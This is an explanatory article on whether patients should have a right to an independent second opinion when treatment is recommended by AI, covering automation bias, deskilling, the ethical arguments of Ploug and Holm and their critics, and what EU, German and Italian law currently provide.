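# Patients' right to an independent second opinion on treatment recommended by AI

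## AI recommendations, second opinions and automation bias: the terms

A second opinion in medicine is a fresh assessment of a diagnosis or treatment plan by someone outside the team that made it. Patients have long sought second opinions on doctors' advice. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the Danish philosophers Ploug and Holm (2023) argued that patients should also have a right to one when the advice draws on an AI system, meaning a program that produces a diagnosis, prediction or treatment recommendation from patient data. Some of these systems now act without a clinician looking at the individual case. Whether patients should have this right is both an ethical and a legal question, and much of the evidence comes from experiments on how clinicians respond to software's answers.

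A hypothetical patient, aged 61, has had pain in her right knee for two years. At the orthopaedic clinic, a surgeon tells her that the clinic's software has analysed her X-rays and records and recommends a knee replacement, and that he or she agrees. The patient cannot tell from this conversation whose judgement she has heard. The surgeon may have examined the knee, decided on surgery and then glanced at the software for confirmation, or may have read the software's recommendation first, seen nothing obviously wrong with it and passed it on.

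In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, two orthopaedic surgeons, Vaishya and Vaish (2026), describe a change from navigation systems, which show a surgeon where an implant is, to AI systems, which may propose where it should go. They hold the surgeon responsible for the operation in both cases. The patient therefore knows who must answer for a mistake, but she still does not know whether the surgeon or the AI system worked out where the implant should go.

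### Three ways to divide the work

In the arrangement closest to traditional practice, the clinician consults the AI system but makes the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one example, AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which software flags suspected growths in the bowel during the examination and the endoscopist decides what to do about them.

Elsewhere the AI system produces the recommendation and a clinician signs it. In Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that in the pilot's first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. That rule still held in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Perrone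 (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals.

An AI system is autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that patient's case. IDx-DR, an eye-screening system on sale since 2018, works this way. It analyses photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that this recommendation is in effect a diagnosis and needs no physician's oversight.

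A service can change how physicians review its AI's prescriptions without looking any different to patients. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels in Utah, has a physician check the prescriptions of its first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports, the software sends the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards, in a weekly check. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Patient 101 scans their face with the same app as patient 100, but no physician has checked patient 101's prescription when it reaches the pharmacy. Every prescription carries a clinician's name at all three stages, so the name is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the case.

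*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) uses a finer grading, the physician Eric Topol's five-level scale of autonomy, which begins with software that only supplies extra information. The cruder division is usually enough for a patient weighing a second opinion, because it is based on whether and when a clinician formed a view of her case.

These terms do not cover a patient who types her symptoms into a general chatbot at home, because no clinician has her case. If she then sees a doctor, that is her first clinical opinion, even if she calls it a second one. *From E-Patients to AI Patients* describes the tools such patients use as powerful and minimally regulated.

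### What makes an opinion a second one

Ploug and Holm define a second opinion as an independent assessment, one not influenced by the views of the treating physician or the physician's team. Kempt and Nagel use the term more loosely, for most kinds of formal cooperation on a diagnosis, and classify second opinions by who or what initiates them.

Patients request some second opinions, usually because the stakes are high and they have reason to doubt what they were told. Physicians request others when they are unsure or want a colleague's expertise. These requests are often informal and hard to tell from ordinary conversation between colleagues, and the patient may never learn of them. Institutional rules trigger the rest, which Kempt and Nagel call case-initiated. In German breast screening, for example, another expert automatically checks the first physician's reading. The woman with the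 bad knee can start only the patient-initiated kind herself, and this is the kind a right to a second opinion would secure.

Whoever requests the second opinion, Kempt and Nagel expect the second assessor to take as much care as they would with a first assessment. The assessor may agree, disagree, or find that the evidence does not yet support any firm diagnosis. For instance, an adviser might tell the knee patient that her hip should be examined before anyone decides on surgery.

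An independent second opinion must come from an adviser outside the original team. Ideally, the adviser also works by blinded review, recording a judgement before seeing the earlier one. This is in tension with Kempt and Nagel's further demand that the physician requesting the opinion hand over all the available evidence. Separating evidence from conclusions resolves the tension. The referral should include the X-rays and examination findings, but the software's recommendation can be withheld until the adviser has recorded a judgement. In practice, though, a referral letter may well open with that recommendation.

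The adviser should not rely on the same software either. Ploug and Holm observe that a "locked" model, one that no longer changes with use, always returns the same output for the same data, so running it again does not check the first result. They would accept a second opinion from a different AI system if it were substantially independent of the first, but they do not specify what that independence would require. For the knee patient, an independent adviser is a clinician whom neither the first surgeon nor the clinic's software has influenced.

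A hypothetical example shows how much the independence of a second opinion matters. Suppose the choice is between operating and waiting, and the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A second doctor working alone is also wrong in 10 out of 100, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Both will then be wrong about the same patient in about 1 case in 100. Now suppose the second doctor adopts the software's answer half the time without judging the case. Of the software's 10 wrong recommendations, the doctor adopts 5 and misjudges about one in ten of the other 5. Between 5 and 6 patients in 100 then receive a wrong recommendation that the second doctor appears to have confirmed.

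Health services have mostly kept second opinions to non-urgent care because another physician has to be found, read the notes, perhaps examine the patient or order new tests, and then give a view. A patient having a stroke cannot wait for that. Ploug and Holm point out that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software when they are short of time, so the usual procedure is least suited to the acute settings where an independent check might be most useful. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, warns that in a life-threatening emergency even explaining the choice can cause harmful delay.

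### How software can bend a clinician's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking and judging for oneself. A surgeon shows automation bias if they would normally examine the hip of a patient with knee pain but skip the examination because software has already recommended a knee replacement. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the bias may also tempt clinicians to disregard contrary data and reverse a correct decision they have already made.

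Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a surgeon replaces a patient's knee but the pain was coming from the hip. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, software that grades arthritis gives no warning about a suspicious shadow in the bone, and the surgeon does not look for one. Omission errors are harder for a patient to suspect because there is no recommendation for her to question. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the underlying habit of treating a missing alert or a low risk score as positive reassurance.

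Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information received. For example, a surgeon who would have put a patient's chance of a good result at 50% might see the AI's estimate of 85% and settle on 75%. A letter from one surgeon can anchor another in the same way, so blinded review matters even when both opinions are human. Sánchez contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses before consulting the system with those who start from its output. He presents these as two ends of a scale and does not claim to have observed two types of doctor.

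Deskilling is a clinician's loss of ability through reliance on a tool. Sánchez appraises a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. He treats the finding only as a signal, because a study of this design cannot rule out other causes. Vaishya and Vaish have a related worry about trainees. They argue that an experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of practice, but a trainee may take the recommendation as the framework and never learn to produce a plan unaided.

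Deskilling, unlike a single biased decision, would reduce the number of people able to give second opinions. Ploug and Holm expect independent physician opinions to become harder to obtain if deskilling spreads.

With an autonomous system there is no clinician at the point of decision for the software to sway. Any error simply reaches the patient.

### Five rights that overlap

Writers on medical AI propose several protections for patients and often mention them together, but each would do something different for the woman at the orthopaedic clinic.

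| Right | What she would get | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The surgeon sets out the risks, benefits and alternatives, and operates only if she agrees | A fresh look at whether the recommendation is correct |
| An explanation | An account of what the software used and why it favoured surgery | Protection against a wrong recommendation with a plausible explanation |
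| Refusal of AI | An assessment by a surgeon who does not use the software | Whatever the software would have added, and a second assessment |
| Human review of an automated decision | A person with the power to change the software's output looks at it | A guarantee that this person is independent |
| A second opinion | A clinician from outside the clinic assesses her knee afresh | A ready answer if the two opinions conflict |

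Scholars disagree about whether a second opinion is part of consent. Ursin and colleagues think it is, because they take consent to include a claim to alternatives as well as a power to refuse. They list eight things doctors should disclose before an AI eye screening, including the patient's right to a second opinion from a trained physician. Yu separates the two because a patient can agree to something without having any means of contesting it. Yu's view fits the knee patient better, since she could sign a valid consent form for an operation she does not need. Patients can also consent with very little information. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes to begin the process with a single sentence: "An AI system will assist your clinician; a human remains responsible for your care." Its plan adds a short fact label and a human-only path for patients who opt out,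 but the opening sentence alone would tell the knee patient almost nothing about her knee.

How much explanation patients are owed is a separate debate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes two sides. One holds that consent has only ever required patients to know an intervention's risks and benefits, not how it works. The other replies that respect for patients requires doctors to be able to explain a recommendation. Ploug and Holm ask for less than a full account of the software's reasoning. They want patients to know what data the system uses, what biases it may have, how well it performs and how the work is divided between system and staff. The knee patient could use this information to judge whether a second opinion is worth seeking.

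Refusal is useful only if the patient has an alternative, as Yu notes. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on British workshops in which 31 patients' representatives, clinicians, developers and other stakeholders discussed software that analyses cell samples from the oesophagus. Ethical and legal experts said that the National Health Service does not generally let patients choose the method of analysis, and that offering such choices might be unethical when resources are short. Participants also thought it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no alternative. The knee patient can certainly decline the operation, but it is much less clear whether she can decline to have software read her X-ray.

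Human review is the closest to a second opinion, and some authors treat the two as the same. Ursin and colleagues read Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation as granting a second opinion when a decision is fully automated. But the article refers to human intervention by the organisation responsible for the decision, so the reviewer may be an employee of the same clinic who has already seen the software's answer. Yu's standard for meaningful human involvement is stricter. Clinicians must be able to understand an AI-mediated decision, intervene in it and reverse its consequences, but they do not have to come from outside the organisation.

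The knee patient has a further difficulty with human review, because her surgeon has already agreed with the software and a clinic could say that the review has taken place. A patient whose prescription came from an autonomous app does not have this difficulty, because no clinician has examined her case yet.

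## The ethical case for a right to a second opinion, and the objections

The knee patient wants to know whether she needs the operation. Her surgeon agrees with the software, but if the surgeon saw its answer first, that agreement is weak evidence. Ploug and Holm base their case for a right to a second opinion on five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
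2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect people less effectively than a second opinion.
4. A second opinion protects people effectively against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

Hardly anyone will dispute that people may protect themselves against harm, and it is easy to accept that AI will cause some. A perfectly accurate system would have to consider every relevant factor, learn from enormous amounts of accurate data, and receive complete and correct information about each new patient. No hospital can supply all that. Ploug and Holm add that it would be wrong to withhold systems until they are perfect, because a system that matches the average physician may already lower costs, and a better one may improve patients' health. Even a careful regulator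 will therefore approve systems that misdiagnose some patients.

### Why consent and refusal protect patients less

Informed consent and refusal let a patient avoid the consequences of an AI error, but neither corrects the error. A patient who refuses AI also loses whatever the software would have got right. That loss grows as the software improves, so Ploug and Holm expect more patients to give up this protection to get the benefit. Their earlier work on consent supports this expectation: people often consent out of habit, partly because they cannot otherwise get what they came for. With a second opinion, the patient can keep the AI recommendation and have someone check it. Ploug and Holm admit that only empirical studies can show whether patients would hold on to this right as AI gets better.

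The basis of the right to refuse AI is also disputed. Ploug and Holm defend it mainly as a political right that lets citizens act on reasonable concerns about AI's role in society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects a defence based on rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns the large language models behind chatbots, doubts that autonomy alone entitles patients to decide which reasoning aids a clinician uses. It gives more weight to objections that protect something specific, such as the privacy of the patient's records. A second opinion avoids most of this dispute, because the knee patient does not have to prove that her worry is reasonable and her surgeon can keep using the software.

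Ploug and Holm compare the right to a second opinion with consent and refusal, but they cite no study in which patients who obtained second opinions on AI advice got better diagnoses. They also claim that the right protects patients against only some of the harm, since a patient who suspects nothing will not ask for a second opinion.

A second opinion could even do harm if the adviser is less accurate than the AI system. A patient who always followed such an adviser would swap good recommendations for bad ones more often than the reverse. Being free to keep the first recommendation helps her only if she can tell which opinion is better. It is uncertain how often this problem arises. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, found the evidence for many claims that AI outperforms doctors unconvincing or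 poorly reported. AI systems have improved a good deal since then, so this criticism doesn't show that doctors are usually better, but it is a reason to ask for figures on the particular system. An adviser with a worse average record may still notice information the software lacked, such as pain when the patient turns her hip.

### A duty to provide, and who pays

Ploug and Holm want a positive right, which obliges the health service to set up a procedure and make second opinions available. A freedom would mean only that nobody may stop the knee patient from seeing another surgeon at their own expense.

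Ploug and Holm concede that a duty to provide second opinions does not follow from the right to protect oneself, but they think it can be justified in the same way as informed consent. A person's right to avoid harm does not by itself oblige a doctor to explain the risks of an operation and offer a choice, but medicine accepts that obligation as a workable way to make sure doctors respect patients' rights. For the same justification to apply to second opinions, they must be effective and nothing must weigh heavily against them. These are the two premises with the least evidence behind them.

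The obvious objection to the right is that second opinions burden patients, physicians and health services. A physician's column from the North Carolina Medical Society lists extra appointments, tests and time, emotional strain for the patient, and tension between physicians who disagree. In a public health service, a surgeon who gives second opinions has less time to see new patients. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that the right may force hard choices about priorities. They suggest that whoever pays should consider how important the decision is for the patient's treatment and how likely the AI system is to be wrong, but they set no thresholds.

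Yu proposes that protection should increase with the AI system's authority and the potential harm, and should also reflect how reversible the decision is. On that standard, the knee patient has a good claim because joint replacement is irreversible, while a patient with a new acne cream has a much weaker one because they can stop using it.

Yu also warns that the patients who would gain most from such rights may be the least able to use them. A shift worker who reads the clinic's language poorly, for example, may never learn that there is a form for requesting a second opinion. Young children and patients with delirium cannot ask at all. Unequal uptake is a serious objection to a right that patients must discover and claim for themselves. It is weaker against Ploug and Holm's version, in which the service pays, though free appointments will not help people who are afraid of offending their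 doctor.

### Whether the same reasons apply to doctors

Doctors also make inaccurate and biased decisions, so Ploug and Holm ask why the right should apply only to AI. They give four reasons: limited explanation, automation bias, deskilling and repeated errors.

Many AI systems are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow step by step how they reach a result. According to Ploug and Holm, a doctor compares possible explanations of the patient's symptoms, chooses the best one and can explain that reasoning when asked. Even "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours" gives the patient a reason. But Ploug and Holm care more about how a doctor explains. A good doctor judges what this patient can take in, what she wants to know and what might frighten her, so that the patient can choose in her own interests. They expect AI systems to outperform doctors in some fields long before the systems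 can explain in this way.

Real doctors often fall short of that ideal. Kempt and Nagel accept that how a doctor reaches a diagnosis may be as hard to explain as how a machine does, although the doctor can still cite the supporting evidence and medical theory. Some critics in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* see a double standard. They compare AI with a drug, whose package insert lists its side effects, and ask why patients should get much more from software. The comparison works well enough for a routine eye screening, but badly for a woman who hears that software recommends removing both her breasts, because she will want to know why a smaller operation would not do. Chatbots have complicated the matter since Ploug and Holm wrote, because they can produce a fluent explanation at any level the patient likes, whether or not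 the recommendation is right.

Ploug and Holm think that if an AI system is likely to do better than a human, patients have a right to be offered its diagnosis even when no physician can reconstruct it, and that a second opinion is part of what makes this acceptable. The argument for a second opinion based on limited explanation is therefore strongest where no clinician can account for the recommendation. It does not apply to a surgeon who has examined the patient's knee and can justify operating without mentioning the software.

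Ploug and Holm consider automation bias another sufficient reason for the right. If physicians tend to adopt the software's answer, a patient may not have had the independent judgement she thinks she had. They point out that physicians already over-rely on existing software, so this reason holds even if AI is no better than doctors. But doctors also defer to one another. A junior doctor may adopt a consultant's diagnosis, and a patient whose notes have passed through four doctors may have had only one real assessment. AI differs mainly in reach, because a hospital can give every clinician the same product for every case.

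Deskilling is the weakest reason for singling out AI. Ploug and Holm cite a study in which primary care physicians described losing clinical knowledge, stereotyping patients more and feeling less confident after electronic medical records were introduced. The study relied on the physicians' own impressions and concerned records software rather than diagnostic AI. More importantly, a doctor who has lost skill also makes worse decisions without the software. Ploug and Holm accept that significant deskilling might support a general right to a second opinion on doctors' decisions.

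Ploug and Holm's remaining reason is that a locked AI model, one that no longer changes, repeats its errors, whereas a doctor can reconsider. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, but Ploug and Holm reply that this makes changing one's mind difficult, not impossible. The point connects with their earlier work on contestability, the idea that patients should be able to challenge an AI diagnosis. A patient who challenges a locked model's diagnosis has to take the question elsewhere, because the model cannot reconsider it as a doctor could.

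Doctors repeat errors too. A surgeon with too much faith in knee replacement may recommend it to one patient after another, but the harm stays within one practice, whereas a model used in many hospitals will make the same mistake in all of them. The argument applies less well to general chatbots because they can answer the same question differently on different days, which would worry Ploug and Holm for a different reason.

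These reasons also apply to recommendations made without AI. They give an especially strong claim to patients whose clinician cannot explain the recommendation or never looked at the case. For most other patients, they support a right to a second opinion on any serious diagnosis, whoever made it. Limiting the right to AI would also be odd, because the knee patient could lose her claim just because the software was down on the day of her appointment.

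### Whether another AI system could give the opinion

Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a physician. A physician's opinion might be less accurate if AI systems come to outperform doctors, and independent physicians will be hard to find if automation bias and deskilling spread. A second AI system could also be cheap once many companies compete, and fast enough for emergencies.

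Ploug and Holm also see advantages in a second opinion from a physician, who can explain the assessment and whose opinion patients may trust more. For now, they favour letting patients choose between a physician and an AI, but they think evidence on cost and performance might eventually justify offering only an AI opinion.

Some patients already use chatbots this way. An excerpt in *Raj Manrai co-wrote this First Opinion piece in STAT*, from Harvard's biomedical informatics department, describes a mother who had taken her son to 17 physicians without learning the cause of his chronic pain. She entered his MRI reports and history into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition of the spinal cord. The story is a good reason to take AI opinions seriously, but it provides little evidence of how often they are right, because parents who received a wrong suggestion are less likely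 to appear in an article.

Ploug and Holm leave open what makes two AI systems independent. A different brand name is not enough, because two products may have been trained on the same X-rays, with the same mistakes in the radiologists' readings, or may run on the same underlying language model.

One practical measure of independence is how often both systems are wrong about the same patient. Suppose each has an error rate of *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The share of patients whom both get wrong is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises this share from 1% to 5.5%. If the only choice is whether to operate, the second system would then confirm more than half of the first one's mistakes. Human doctors' errors are correlated too, since some cases are hard for everyone. Before calling two AI systems independent, a health service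 could at least test both on past cases in which the right answer is known.

Two systems with unrelated errors would still share a limitation if both worked only from the knee patient's existing X-rays and notes. A clinician can examine her hip, ask what she does all day and order a test that nobody had considered. A clinician can also be held responsible for the result. A post on a BMJ blog argues that when a colleague's mistaken second opinion leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis, the blame cannot reasonably fall on the physician alone. Software cannot share the blame, although its manufacturer may be liable.

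For a second opinion on an elective operation, a clinician is the better choice while the independence of AI systems remains unmeasured. The case for an AI opinion is much stronger when no independent clinician is available and the patient cannot wait.

### When the physician and the AI system disagree

Kempt and Nagel approach second opinions from the physician's perspective. When two doctors with similar expertise and the same evidence reach different diagnoses, philosophers call it a peer disagreement. Kempt and Nagel adopt the view that each doctor should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own and become less confident in their own diagnosis. The treating physician has to justify the final decision, and the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.

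A physician cannot argue with the AI systems that Kempt and Nagel describe, but has no good grounds to ignore an accurate one either. Kempt and Nagel compare this to consulting a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees and then dies before the two can discuss it. The physician should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. Today's chatbots respond to arguments, which weakens part of the comparison, but they cannot take responsibility either.

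Their solution is the "rule of disagreement". The physician and an AI system each make a diagnosis, and another physician gives an opinion only if the two conflict. Kempt and Nagel would apply the rule even when the patient asks for a second opinion, so she would get one from a human only if the AI system disagreed with her doctor. The rule would not help the knee patient, because her surgeon and the software already agree.

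The rule also works properly only if the physician judges the case before seeing the software's answer. In the earlier example, a physician and the software are each wrong about 10 patients in 100. If the physician judges alone and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree on 82 patients and both be wrong about only 1 of those. The other 18 patients go to another physician, and they include 9 of the 10 the software got wrong. If the physician instead adopts the software's answer half the time, the two will agree on 91 patients and both be wrong about 5 or 6 of them, so only 4 or 5 of the software's errors will go to another physician.

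Kempt and Nagel recognise this danger and compare it to the danger of drivers trusting an autopilot with tasks it was never certified for. They want professional ethics to require physicians to do their own diagnostic work before turning to the AI system. Busy physicians may not always do so, and a system that hides the AI's output until the physician has entered a diagnosis would be more dependable. Their answer on deskilling is better, because physicians who always make the first diagnosis keep practising the skill.

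In *Agree to disagree*, a reply in the same journal, Jongsma and Sand (2022) objected that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does, because two assessors may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. A physician who treats the software's output as confirmation should therefore be able to explain why it counts as confirmation, which is difficult when the system is opaque. Jongsma and Sand worry less about simple visual tasks such as recognising skin cancer. They argue that a consistent rule must also send cases of agreement to another physician. AI would then make diagnosis slower than it was before, which they consider a substantial reason to reject the rule. They would prefer more interpretable systems and better training for the physicians who oversee them.

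Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can mislead, but they ask for too much. In the example, 81 of the 82 agreements are correct when the physician judges first, and it would be hard to justify 82 further consultations to find one mistake. Their objection is much stronger when the physician sees the output before judging. The knee patient's surgeon may have done so, which gives the patient a reason to want a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel's rule does not recognise that reason.

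*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) applies the rule to a hypothetical emergency. A 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs, because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Calling in another doctor would delay treatment, and that doctor might propose a third option. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the first doctor could instead reconsider, treating the software's output as one more piece of evidence, and settle on a short course of blood thinners. They oppose any standard procedure for disagreements, though they accept that a second opinion is sometimes the right response.

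Delay is a good objection in this case. It is much weaker when a patient has had a painful knee for two years and can usually wait a few more weeks. A third option may not help a doctor who must act quickly, but a patient who learns that competent doctors disagree has learned something important about her choice. For the patient with the clot, the decision may depend on whether she is more afraid of bleeding or of another clot, and no specialist can decide that for her.

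### Patient rights beside risk-based regulation

A health service could also try to protect patients by making sure that unsafe AI systems never reach them. Risk-based regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, sorts AI systems by the danger they pose and places duties on the organisations that develop and use them. Ploug, Holm and three colleagues argued in a 2025 commentary in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* that this is not enough. As the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* reports, they think the approach overlooks patients' individual preferences and the long-term effects of AI on health care, and leaves patients without power in the regulatory process. They ask for four rights in relation to AI-generated diagnosis and treatment plans:

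- to request an explanation
- to give or withdraw consent
- to seek a second opinion
- to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without the patient's consent.

The last of these covers cases where the patient may not have gone to a doctor, for instance if software inferred an illness from her social media posts.

Ploug and Holm explained the reasoning for this position in their earlier paper. A regulator assesses a system across a population and cannot assess the risk to one patient in one clinic. It also cannot predict how clinicians will change once several AI systems are in use. And it decides which risks are acceptable on behalf of people who might decide differently. The knee patient, for example, may care more about avoiding an unnecessary operation than about ending her pain quickly.

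Some legal scholars share the concern. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* describes the AI Act as almost entirely sidelining the people affected by AI systems, leaving them little chance to act before harm occurs. In *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, van Kolfschooten (2024) proposed a set of European-level rights. According to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, these include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact.

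There is still a strong case for relying mainly on regulation, which Ploug and Holm themselves call necessary. It spares patients from having to protect themselves, and it covers people who are unconscious, very young or too ill to ask questions. It can also deal with errors that no individual patient could notice. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used algorithm with a racial bias. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients enrolled in a programme for high-risk patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients whom the algorithm passed over received no recommendation, so they had nothing to take to a second doctor. Finding the bias required comparing large numbers of patients, and a regulator can require developers to make that comparison before any hospital buys the software.

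## What the law gives patients today

None of the laws below entitles a patient to an independent clinician's opinion just because AI shaped the recommendation. Some patients can still get one under older rules, which apply whether or not the first doctor used AI. For example, if the knee patient has public health insurance in Germany, her insurer must pay for a second opinion because knee replacement is on the official list of operations that qualify. Most of the newer laws on AI require only that someone tell the patient about the software or that a professional stay involved, and that professional can be the surgeon who has already agreed with the software.

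### The EU's right to human intervention

In the official text on EUR-Lex, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision about surgery would almost certainly be significant enough. Ursin and colleagues read the article as a right to a second opinion, which is a different right.

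Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, a decision may use health data only if the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Hospitals usually process patients' records on the ground that care requires it, which Article 22 does not accept for automated decisions. An EU clinic that wanted an autonomous system to screen patients' eyes would therefore normally need each patient's explicit consent.

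If the patient consents, the clinic must still let her give her point of view, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use her data, here the clinic, so the reviewer can be one of its own staff. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be a doctor or to examine the patient. The patient can also complain to a data protection authority, but it supervises the use of data and does not make medical diagnoses.

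Even this modest right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated when it happens without human intervention. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that a clinician's meaningful involvement may take a medical decision outside Article 22. The knee patient's clinic could therefore argue that the article doesn't apply because her surgeon agreed with the recommendation.

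Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a signature alone should not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when granting or refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, a hospital's risk score might count as an automated decision if doctors nearly always follow it. But a court might well treat a surgeon, who can examine the knee and ask about the pain, differently from a bank clerk looking at a score.

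The knee patient would also have trouble proving her case. She would need to show what the surgeon did before agreeing with the software's recommendation, but she was not present when the surgeon used it. If she won, the clinic would owe her human intervention, which could mean that a colleague at the same clinic looks at the same X-rays.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that patients have to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out both readings. A prohibition would bind clinics whether or not anyone complains, while a right would protect only patients who know that a machine made the decision. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions under Article 22 and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. That duty is certain only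 where the decision is fully automated, so patients may lose both this information and the right to human intervention when a clinician is involved.

The article's wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that it would replace Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states no longer contained the change. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package was still in the legislative process in spring 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law that amends the AI Act, has already passed.

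### The AI Act and Italy's disclosure rule

The AI Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers products, such as medical devices, that already need safety checks under other EU laws. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage.

The knee software is high-risk under the AI Act through Annex I. Santangelo and colleagues explain that software informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa medical device. In practice, devices in that class or higher need an outside body's assessment, which makes them high-risk under the Act.

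Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties could improve the surgeon's review, and the logs might later show what the software recommended, but the surgeon who operates can also be the person who oversees the software.

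Outside medicine, the Act does require more than one person to check some AI output. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU lawmakers could have written a similar rule for irreversible treatment. That would be closer to a second opinion than anything the Act now offers patients, although both people could still work for the same hospital.

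Under Article 50, people must be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This helps someone who describes her symptoms to a hospital's chatbot. The knee patient spoke only to her surgeon, so the rule does not help her.

Article 86 looks more useful. It lets a person obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision affects them significantly in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). But the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, a limit that remains in the text as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 86*). A patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue could therefore ask for an explanation, but the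 knee patient could not, because her software is high-risk only as a medical device. AlgoSoc notes that the article also does not apply where EU law already gives a right to an explanation, as the GDPR does for some automated decisions.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for Annex I products (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, online guide).

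| Rule | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to the knee software until August 2028, as the bottom row shows. The law firm Cobalt (2026) warned its readers not to overlook this date. Until then, Santangelo and colleagues note, the EU assesses AI medical devices under its medical device rules alone.

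Italy requires more disclosure than the AI Act. Under Article 7 of its Law 132 of 2025, patients have a right to be informed when AI is used in their care, whether or not they deal with it directly. The same article leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to doctors. An Italian surgeon would have to tell the knee patient about the software, and she could then ask how much it had influenced the recommendation. Article 7 would not help her get another surgeon's view, because under the law a doctor has already made the decision.

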